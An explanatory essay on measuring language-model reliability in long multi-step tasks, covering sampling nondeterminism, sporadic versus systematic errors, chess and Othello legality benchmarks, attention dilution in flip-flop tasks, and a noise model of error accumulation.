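# Measuring the reliability of language models in multi-step tasks with unpredictable errors

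## How a language model works through a long task, and what counts as an unpredictable error

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue whatever text it receives by training on a great deal of text. Companies now give these models tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, such as reconciling accounts or changing software. During these tasks, a model sometimes makes a mistake on a step it usually gets right, and nothing in the input explains why. Reliability researchers study how often these errors happen, where they come from and how to measure them.

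Suppose a model keeps a running total of a column of figures and adds the first fifty-seven correctly. At the fifty-eighth, it adds 67 to 1,284 and writes 1,341 instead of 1,351, so every later total is ten too low. When the same model is given the same column again, it writes 1,351. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a similar task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and models that were nearly perfect at the first addition still made errors at later ones.

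### From tokens to actions

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. For the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it increases. Another piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support model has four possible next actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity, the example treats each action as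 a single token.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. At a temperature of 1, the decoder would deny the request about one time in fifty, although the model ranks that action last.

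The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next one, and the loop repeats. Autoregressive generation means producing text this way, one token at a time, with each choice depending on all the tokens before it. The model's context is the text it works from, including its instructions, any documents and its own output so far. Once the wrong total is in the context, the model computes every later token from text that includes it. The model may correct the error later in its output, but the loop never changes tokens already written.

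The error at the fifty-eighth figure may therefore be the result of an unlucky draw. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 99.9%, the decoder will pick a wrong one about once in a thousand attempts, and studying the column of figures will not reveal a reason for it.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the most probable token. Users normally get it by setting the temperature to zero. The output can still vary because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in rounding can change which one scores higher. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the company Thinking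 Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. After its engineers made the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Greedy decoding also doesn't help when a model's most probable token is wrong, because the model then repeats the same mistake on every run. It isn't always available, either. According to LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default.

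Many current models also write intermediate text for themselves, called "thinking" here, before they answer. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that thinking is always on and that the model decides when and how much to think. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the model generates thinking in the same token-by-token loop as the rest of its output. Two runs of the same column can therefore produce different thinking, and so reach the fifty-eighth figure with different contexts, even though the user typed the same thing.

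An agent is a language model run in a second loop, with tools. Software reads the model's output as an action, such as a search, a database query or a refund, carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A difference of a few tokens can now matter a good deal. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, one run asks a database for records whose status is "active", while another asks for those that are "active" or "pending". Runs can also differ for reasons outside the model, because databases change and websites fail to respond. A second run counts as a repeat of the first only if someone has frozen or recorded all of these outside conditions.

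### Sporadic, systematic and trigger-free errors

A step is the smallest part of a task that someone can mark right or wrong on its own, such as one addition or one move in a game. A run is one complete attempt at a task. A sporadic error is a wrong step that the same model gets right in most runs of the same input, while a systematic error recurs in all or nearly all of them. Some errors fit neither definition. If a step goes wrong in six runs out of ten, it is most useful to report that rate.

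*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses two terms from statistics to divide a model's error into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to answer inconsistently. It compares inconsistent failures to industrial accidents. Because of bias, getting the same answer every time doesn't show that the answer is right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports repeated runs of coding agents on 50 tasks, in which Llama 4 was consistently wrong on 33 and GPT-5 on 19. On such tasks, the agents tended to settle on the same faulty fix.

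An error is trigger-free if nobody has found a feature of the input that sets it off, though such a trigger may well exist. "Trigger-free" is different from "sporadic", although the literature sometimes confuses the two. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) were early users of the phrase "sporadic errors", in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. They trained small models to remember a single bit of information and found a long tail of mistakes that they could not predict. But they counted mistakes across several hundred thousand different sequences and did not repeat any sequence to see whether its mistake came back. A sequence that failed once might have failed every time, so in the terms used here, those errors were trigger-free and possibly systematic.

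Capability is whether a model can do a task in at least one of several runs. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds at the tasks it can do. An average score mixes the two. A model that scores 50% may get the same half of the tasks right every time, or it may get each task right in half of its runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. They use "reliability" more broadly, to also include how a system performs under altered conditions, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. On their account, a weak system can still be highly reliable within its limits.

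*CrossProjection* (2026) shows that a stable score can hide changes in individual answers. A model called Terra answered the same 96 questions about views of buildings twice and got 46 right each time. On the second run, ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right.

The two properties can also improve at different speeds. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models diagnose the causes of faults, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, the stronger model, than for Luna. The share solved on some attempts and missed on others was 7–8% for Sol and 32–36% for Luna, so most of Sol's advantage was in reliability.

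### Failures that only look sporadic

If a model cannot do a task, it fails in every run, and repetition soon exposes this. Missing knowledge is harder to recognise, because a model that lacks a fact will often guess, and its guesses can differ from run to run. A model asked five times for a price from a list it has never seen may give five different answers. Such an error is not sporadic in the sense used here, even though the answers look random, because the model does not get the step right in most runs. Sinha and colleagues ruled out both explanations by giving their models the values to look up and the order in which to add them, so the models only had to carry out the plan.

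Errors that an adversary provokes are also a separate category. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the attacker has caused the error deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks for this reason and study only natural variation and accidental faults.

Faults in the serving system, which runs a model for its users, are the hardest to separate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration, affecting 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The failures depended on the size of the batch and on which operations had run just before, so a prompt could succeed once and fail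 the next time. A user who repeated the prompt could reasonably have called the error sporadic, and would not have found the trigger by rewording it.

A similar problem affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced some user complaints to a bug that deleted the model's earlier thinking at every turn once a session had sat idle for more than an hour. Users saw the agent forget things and repeat itself. The engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

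These cases are the best argument for reading "trigger-free" as "trigger not found yet". They also mean that any reliability figure applies only to a particular combination of model, software and servers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adopt a rule from older branches of engineering that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence, which is no longer valid once the conditions change.

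### Repeating the input, then changing it

Testers can classify an error by repeating the identical input many times and then changing it slightly. For the slip at the fifty-eighth figure, a tester saves the whole context up to that point and has the model continue from it a hundred times. If the model writes the correct figure, 1,351, in ninety-nine of those runs, the error is sporadic. The tester then makes three altered versions, one with 67 changed to 68, one with two earlier figures swapped and one with the column renamed, and runs each a hundred times. If each version produces only an error or two, the tester can treat the error as trigger-free, although a hundred runs per version could easily miss a trigger that only doubled the error rate.

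The tester needed to save the whole context because something earlier in it could have caused the error. If the model had written 1,341 in nearly all of the hundred continuations, the cause would already have been in the context, perhaps in a stray line of thinking. The chance event would then have happened before the addition, and the tester would need to look for it in the step that produced that line.

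Now suppose a model copies amounts from invoices into a ledger, and one total is far too low. The tester repeats the input a hundred times, and the total is wrong every time. The invoice comes from a German supplier who writes twelve hundred and fifty euros as "1.250", which the model reads as one and a quarter. When the tester changes it to "1250", every run is correct. This error is systematic and its trigger is known. In a single run, it would have looked just like the slip in addition, because in both cases a good model gets an easy figure wrong.

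*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this form, carried out at Google. The test has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt, but its estimated chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times running was 92.4%. Across the models, about half of the shortfall on this stricter measure came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and about half from questions that it failed in only some.

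Changing the questions, rather than only repeating them, showed a difference between failures within one model and failures across models. Within one model they looked close to random, since failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that the model would fail the others. Across models they looked much less random. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three versions together produced 11 failures in 324 runs. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four versions followed the same logic and had a clear answer. Something about the one that most models failed triggers the error, though a person would find it no different from the others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a comparable effect from rewording, comparing the questions a model gets right in at least one phrasing with those it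 gets right in all of them.

The Google figures do not measure the error rate in ordinary work. The team kept only questions that some model had already failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Each item is also a single question, whereas a long task gives a model hundreds of chances to make an error. Anyone who plans to give a model a long task needs to know how often sporadic errors occur, whether a system that writes one token at a time can avoid them at all, and how to measure them before relying on the model's work.

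## Illegal moves and lost positions in board games

Each player makes about forty moves in a typical game of chess, and software can check whether each one is legal. The rules are exact, so legality is not a matter of judgement, as the quality of a summary might be. A player needs to know the current position to be sure of making a legal move. If a model tries to move a bishop through a pawn, it has either lost track of the pawn or misapplied the rule about bishops. Researchers therefore use chess, Othello and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi to study state tracking, or keeping a correct record of a situation as it changes.

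### The board or the list of moves

A tester can present a game to a model as a list of the moves so far or as a description of the board. In chess, a list might begin "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", meaning that each player moved the king's pawn two squares and then brought out a knight. The list doesn't show where the pieces stand now, so this format tests state tracking, which here means working out the current position by following every move from the start.

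The usual way to describe a chess position in text is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). It lists the board row by row, using a letter for each piece and a digit for each run of empty squares, so "4P3" means four empty squares, a white pawn and three more empty squares. FEN also records a few facts that a picture of the board leaves out, such as whether a player has lost the right to castle because the king or rook has moved. A model that receives FEN doesn't need to remember the game, but it still has to read the position correctly and apply the rules. This can be difficult, because a normally legal move becomes illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack.

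*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests these skills with separate questions. In some, the model has to list the pieces or the legal moves in a given position. In others, it has to write out the position that results from a given starting position and up to fifteen moves.

### Bad moves are a different problem

A legal move can still lose the game, and strong players often miss the best one. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a set of 100 positions, each with a single best move according to the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI tested five experienced human players on a sample of the puzzles. The top two, one of whom was rated 2400, found the best move 75% of the time. A player of that strength hardly ever makes an illegal move, so a low score on such puzzles is evidence of weak play, not of losing track of the position.

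Some bad moves are relevant to reliability. Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, using a variant of chess in which every capture also destroys the pieces next to it. On average, the models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much as in the same positions under the normal rules. In some cases a model worked out in its thinking that a move was bad under the new rule and then played it anyway, failing to use knowledge it had.

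### What happens when models can ask for the legal moves

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested over 50 models. Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. The model starts every turn with no record of the game, and it can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three invalid responses at the same point or if ten exchanges pass without it making a move.

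A model in this test doesn't need to track the game because it can look up the board and the legal moves. Even so, among the 44 models that scored any points, those without thinking lost an average of 71.9% of their games by breaking the procedure, compared with 24.4% for those with thinking. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, lost 60% of its games this way, while OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at the medium thinking setting. Kolasani and colleagues call these failures instruction-following errors. These errors include malformed commands as well as illegal moves, so the percentages are better evidence of how well models follow a simple routine than of how well they keep track of a board.

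The better models then played Dragon 1, a chess program with adjustable strength, which allowed the researchers to estimate an Elo rating. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player has rating $R$ and the opponent has rating $R_i$, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

Kolasani and colleagues found the value of $R$ at which the expected scores add up to the points the model won, then added 35 to it because the models always played black. This gave o3 a rating of 758 at its low thinking setting. The average Chess.com player is rated about 611, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen is rated 2839. Against Dragon 1 at the level with an estimated rating of 1375, o3 took 3% of the points.

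Two of the weaker models were also given different information in games against the random opponent. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that the only action left was to make a move, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. When the models got the board in FEN, removing access to the legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini's from 95.0% to 86.7%. Each figure comes from only 30 games. Grok 3 Mini's drop of eight points out of 30 is probably real, but o4-mini's drop of two and a half could easily be chance.

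### What happens when models cannot see the board

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from state tracking, a tester needs to give a model the same positions with and without the board. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) did this as part of a study of 13 models and over 800 games. The models played in four modes. In Bullet, the model sees the board and must answer without reasoning. In Blitz, it may reason before it answers, and Standard is the equivalent for models with built-in thinking. In Blindfold, it gets only the moves, as a conversation between the two players, and must reconstruct the board.

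The researchers gave the models 1,000 positions in addition to the full games and recorded how often the chosen move was legal. The table compares Blindfold with the mode in which each model could see the board and reason.

| Model | Board | Board and legal moves | Past moves only | Past moves and legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 99.8% | 43.6% | 97.8% |
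| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 44.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 77.3% | 98.2% |

All four thinking models did worse when given only the past moves instead of the board, by 11 percentage points for o3 and 47 for Doubao. Of the two models without thinking, GPT-4.1 did no worse and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to rebuild the board move by move and had trouble in long games. GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move, as if guessing, while Claude seemed to reconstruct the position without writing much about it. Some of the thinking models' drop may also come from the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which a long reconstruction can use up.

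Giving the models a list of legal moves raised nearly every score above 95%. This shows that the models could usually write a move in the right form, and that most of their illegal moves came from failing to work out what was allowed. It doesn't show that they had lost track of the board and that the list restored it, because a player can choose a legal move from a list without knowing the position, as the random opponent does.

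A separate test of 200 questions suggests that ignorance of the rules wasn't the main problem either. Given a position and a square, DeepSeek-R1 named the piece correctly every time, and 99.2% of the moves it listed for that piece were legal. Yet when it had to choose its own move from a full board, more than one in six was illegal. GPT-4.1 found it easier to read the board than to work out what the pieces could do. It recognised 98% of the pieces, but about a tenth of the moves it listed for them were illegal.

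Training can greatly increase how often a model makes legal moves. The small model Qwen3-8B made a legal move only 9.8% of the time when it was given the board but no list of legal moves. After Liu and colleagues trained it on chess, with rewards based on Stockfish's analysis, it reached 87.6%.

### Legal play by late 2026

In 2024, well-known models often made illegal moves even when they were given the position. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-4o answered 12.7% of them with an illegal move, and Claude 3 Opus did so on 46.4%.

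By early 2026 the best models had improved greatly. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models from five companies played each other on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with 40 games for each pair. The models received the board in FEN and the full list of past moves, but not the legal moves. After an illegal or badly written move, the model received only a notice that the move was invalid, and it had three more tries before it lost the game.

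The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. Grok 4 and o3 needed about 0.5 to 1.7. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten.

Newer models are similarly reliable but still attempt some illegal moves. In public leaderboard games up to early December 2026, models were shown both the board and the past moves. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move was legal 99.5% of the time over 61 games, compared with 99.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon over 13 games and 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 over 11. The samples are small, especially for the last two. Play has also become much stronger. No model in ChessArena could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, but Gemini 4 Carbon's leaderboard rating is now about 600 points above Maia-1100's.

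The strongest models' moves are therefore nearly always legal, but a whole game without an illegal move is less certain than these percentages suggest. Suppose that a model's moves are legal 99.5% of the time, that it makes 40 moves in a game, and that every move carries the same independent risk. The chance of at least one illegal move is

$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 0.18$$

so about 18% of games would contain one. At 99.8% the figure would be about 8%, and at 98.2% it would be about 52%. Under strict rules that end the game at the first illegal move, a model that is right 199 times out of 200 would forfeit nearly one game in five.

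Allowing a second attempt makes a great difference if errors are independent. With the same 0.5% risk on every attempt, two illegal attempts in a row would occur in only about one game in a thousand. But real errors may not be independent. If a model averages one illegal move every five games but makes them in clusters of four, only one game in twenty contains any.

### Slips and positions that always defeat a model

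Illegal moves cluster, at least in weaker models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that in games with many retries, typically only 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. They suggest this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings, after which positions become more complex and less familiar. The number of retries a model needed also varied between opponents and was closely related to the opponent's strength. When a model's king was in check (under attack), a frequent failure was to propose a move that left it in check.

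The Spectator's *LLM chess* describes a similar pattern in a contest between models, which opened sensibly and then made serious errors. It takes this as a sign that their "mental model" is deficient, but illegal moves alone cannot establish that. The Game Arena models received the current board on every turn, so a model that ignored an attack on its king had not necessarily forgotten where the attacking piece was. It could have misread the FEN, or read it correctly and overlooked the check while comparing moves.

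It's also unclear how many of these errors are sporadic. The averages from Game Arena don't show this, because a full game reaches a new position on nearly every turn. The illegal-move rates from ChessArena are also averages, so they don't show whether a model fails in the same positions every time.

Retries can partly show whether illegal moves are random or caused by hard positions. If a model had an independent 0.5% risk of an illegal move on each attempt, it would fail four times in a row about once in 1.6 billion turns. A game lost through four straight failures would be strong evidence that the position was hard for that model. A successful retry is less informative because the input now includes the fact that the first move was invalid, so the model may avoid an error that it would otherwise have repeated.

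To classify the errors properly, a tester would rerun the position before each illegal move many times without any warning, as with the addition slip. If the model kept ignoring the same check, the tester could look for the trigger by moving the attacking piece closer to the king or removing an unrelated pawn.

### Nearly perfect moves from an incoherent board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model called Othello-GPT to predict moves in Othello. Players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. The model learned only from lists of moves and never saw a board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it made an illegal move only about once in 10,000 attempts.

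The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it read nearly all of them correctly. When they edited that activity to change the colour of a disc, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to match the altered board. The model had learned something that worked like a board and used it to choose moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) later extended the approach to a model trained on records of real chess games.

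In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on ten million games in which Stockfish had marked the legal moves and their values. Strong play by these models is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can learn from game records alone.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why a high rate of legal moves can be misleading. The researchers trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. Nearly every turn the models proposed was possible. But the street map reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist, including some that passed over other streets. When the researchers occasionally forced a model to take a different turn from the one it proposed, it often failed to reach its destination.

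Their tests check whether a model can tell when different sequences of moves lead to the same position. If they do, the model should treat the same continuations as legal after both. If they lead to different positions, and some continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should recognise the difference. The taxi models often failed these tests, and so did an Othello model trained on championship games, although its moves were nearly always legal. A model trained on random Othello games did well, perhaps because random play covers many positions that good players avoid.

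Nearly all of a model's moves can be legal even if its map of the game is incoherent, because the legality of a single move depends on very little of the position. Connect Four has seven columns that hold six discs each. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game cannot make an illegal move in the first six turns, because no column can be full yet, and it will make few for some time afterwards. In chess, whether a bishop can move from c1 to g5 depends mainly on the four squares along its path and on whether the move leaves the king in check. A model that has misplaced a pawn on the far side of the board can still make this move legally, and perhaps several more, before the mistake has any effect.

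A model can also learn which moves usually follow which. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-4's training data included records of chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without thinking, made legal moves 99.6% of the time in the leaderboard games, while the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo made them less than half the time in the same games. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the Instruct model's chess ability to memorised patterns. If so, its rate of legal moves in ordinary games would be a poor guide to how it would handle unusual positions.

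Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues partly checked for this by starting some games from 20 different openings, and the models' retry rates followed much the same pattern. But these were among the most popular openings on a large chess website, so the models' training data probably included many games that began with them. Starting from randomly generated legal positions would be a harder test. Testers could also have the model write out the whole board after every move, so that a misplaced pawn counts as an error even if the next move is legal.

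## Why models lose track: memory, attention and accumulated noise

A model that has only a list of chess moves must find the latest move that changed e4 to know which piece stands there. A model keeping a running total must find the latest total before it can continue. Large language models do this kind of lookup mainly through attention, a calculation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Attention usually retrieves the right item, but researchers disagree about why it sometimes fails and how many of a model's errors these failures explain.

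### How attention retrieves an earlier item

Inside a transformer, each token is a vector, or list of numbers. From this vector the model computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, and each comparison gives a score. Softmax, the formula that also produces the probabilities of the next token, turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The model then blends the values in proportion to the weights:

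$$\text{result} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value. If one token gets nearly all the weight, the result is nearly that token's value, and the model has in effect looked that value up. A large model does many of these lookups at once, in units called heads, and repeats this over dozens of layers.

Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every lookup mixes in a little of every other token's value. Suppose the right token scores 5 points more than each of the others. It gets 94% of the weight among 10 tokens, 60% among 100 and only 13% among 1,000. Now suppose each token's value is 0 or 1, the right token holds a 1, and 600 of the other 999 hold a 0. The weighted average is 0.48, so a model that rounds to the nearer digit answers 0. If the other digits had split evenly, the average would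 have been 0.56 and the answer would have been right. Because the error depends on the whole context, looking only at the step where it happened wouldn't reveal its cause.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is inevitable if the scores stay within fixed limits, because each weight then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. Training can postpone the problem by widening the gap between scores. If the right token scored 12 points above every other token, it would keep over 99% of the weight among 1,000 tokens.

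A model often needs the most recent of several matching items, so position matters as well as content. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, argue that standard attention handles this badly because it scores content and position independently. Suppose a matching token starts with 10 points and any other token with 0, and each loses 0.1 points per token of distance. If the only match is 150 tokens back, its score is −5, and an irrelevant token just before the current one gets over a hundred times as much weight. If matches are two and four tokens back, they score 9.8 and 9.6, so the outdated one gets 45% of their combined weight. A larger distance penalty would fix the second case but make the first worse. Real models have many attention heads and can do better, but experiments have found much the same conflict.

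### Remembering a single digit

Liu and colleagues designed their 2023 test of "sporadic errors", flip-flop language modelling, to isolate this kind of lookup. A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In the test, a string consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit that follows it, "ignore" has no effect, and the digit after "read" must be the one stored most recently. For example:

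write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read ?

The first instruction stores a 1 and the third replaces it with a 0. The three ignored digits change nothing, so the answer is 0. A model that copied the last digit, the most common digit or the first one written would answer 1.

The researchers trained transformers on strings of 256 instructions, about 80% of which were "ignore". The models could appear perfect on new strings of the same kind. The researchers also tested them on strings with 98% "ignore" instructions, where the latest write is often far back, and on strings with only 10%, where many outdated writes are close to the latest one. The models made errors on both. The number of errors varied greatly between models that differed only in the random elements of their training, and even between successive stages of one training run.

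For comparison, the team trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes. In this task it only has to store one bit and replace it at each write, so it never has to search the context. With a twentieth of the training examples, a one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 training runs. This doesn't mean recurrent networks are better at language in general, where a fixed-size memory has to hold much more than one bit.

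Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with suitable weights can also do the task, so the problem was that training didn't reliably find those weights. They trained 10,625 models to look for a remedy. Adding the rare kinds of string to the training data worked best by far, and 6 of 25 models trained this way made no errors that the team could detect. Larger networks and more training on the original strings helped much less.

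The team also tried regularisation, which changes training to discourage fragile solutions. Randomly blanking half of the numbers in the token vectors during training helped on strings with few writes, as did a penalty for spreading attention widely, which cut errors by about a factor of ten. None of these methods eliminated the errors. Sharper attention could still fail by putting nearly all the weight on the wrong write, such as the first one in the string, so dilution is only part of the explanation.

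Liu and colleagues put flip-flop tasks into ordinary English for language models with around ten billion parameters and again found rare errors, which became more likely in longer strings. They called these failures attention glitches and suggested that glitches cause some of the errors language models make in practice, but did not test this.

### Better ways to represent position

Later experiments removed most of these errors by changing how the model represents position. Opper and colleagues trained small transformers on the flip-flop task with several methods. The table gives the share of strings in which a model got every answer right, averaged over four training runs.

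| Method | Many writes (10% "ignore") | Few writes (98% "ignore") |
|---|---|---|
| No position information | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Rotary encoding | 100% | 72.8% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100% | 93.4% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100% | 100% |

Without position information, a model can tell writes from other instructions but has trouble finding the latest write. Rotary encoding, which Meta's Llama models use, rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. This worked well when the latest write was nearby and less well when it was far away. Opper and colleagues' method, threshold relative attention, first discards tokens whose content scores too low, then measures distance only among the rest. Once the ignored instructions are gone, the latest write is the nearest item, however long ago it occurred. The Forgetting Transformer also gives less weight to older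 tokens, but it measures distance in the ordinary way.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer strings, training models on up to 64 tokens and testing them on strings about 500 times as long. With ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty for distance much as in the example above, accuracy on strings with few writes stayed at 99.7% or higher. With rotary encoding, no model did appreciably better than chance at 1,024 tokens. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that softmax always takes some weight from existing tokens when new ones arrive, but replacing it with a formula that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero didn't change the rotary result.

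The 2023 errors therefore came from particular designs and training data, and a transformer can avoid them. But 99.7% accuracy still means three wrong answers in a thousand on a task that requires remembering only one digit.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried to predict how often full-size language models fail without examining their billions of parameters. They studied long, repetitive tasks, such as adding large numbers, in which each step depends on only a few tokens.

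They start with an ideal transformer that always does the task correctly and treat the real model as a copy with slightly inaccurate attention, so that irrelevant tokens affect its calculations. The final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, then differs a little from the ideal one. As long as the difference is small, the right token is still the closest match. The model makes an error when the length of the difference exceeds a threshold, $\tau$. A model can therefore be slightly wrong internally at every step and still produce a long stretch of correct output.

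Consider the largest difference that occurs anywhere in a run. Raju and Netrapalli assume that it can point in $q$ independent directions, where $q$ roughly represents the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Its size in each direction, $E_i$, varies from input to input according to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. The whole output is correct if

$$E_1^2 + E_2^2 + \dots + E_q^2 < \tau^2$$

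The variance increases with the length of the task, $c$, because more irrelevant tokens contribute. If their contributions are independent, they partly cancel and $v$ grows in proportion to $c$. If the same inaccurate key keeps pushing in the same direction, they accumulate and $v$ grows in proportion to $c^2$. Setting $v = \sigma^2 c^{2\alpha}$ covers both cases, with $\alpha = 1/2$ for the first and $\alpha = 1$ for the second. The sum of $q$ squared normal variables follows a standard distribution, the chi-squared, which gives the accuracy:

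$$a(c) = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is the lower incomplete gamma function, the same integral taken only up to its second argument. The noise rate $r$ is the variance of the errors relative to the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli set $\alpha$ to 1, so they fit only $r$ and $q$ to the data.

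With $q = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the formula simplifies to

$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A user who tested this model only on tasks of length 50 would have little warning of how badly it does at 200.

For very long tasks, the second argument of $\gamma$, written here as $x$, is small, so $\gamma(q/2, x)$ is close to $x^{q/2}$ divided by $q/2$. Because $x$ shrinks in proportion to $c^{-2\alpha}$, accuracy shrinks in proportion to $c^{-\alpha q}$. (The main text of the paper gives the exponent as $-2\alpha q$, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with the one here.) In the example, doubling the length of a very long task divides the accuracy by four.

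### How well the noise formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking, on about 200,000 different prompts. There were eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of small multiplications and additions
- choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours
- moving discs in the Tower of Hanoi
- adding decimal numbers
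- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying by 7,869

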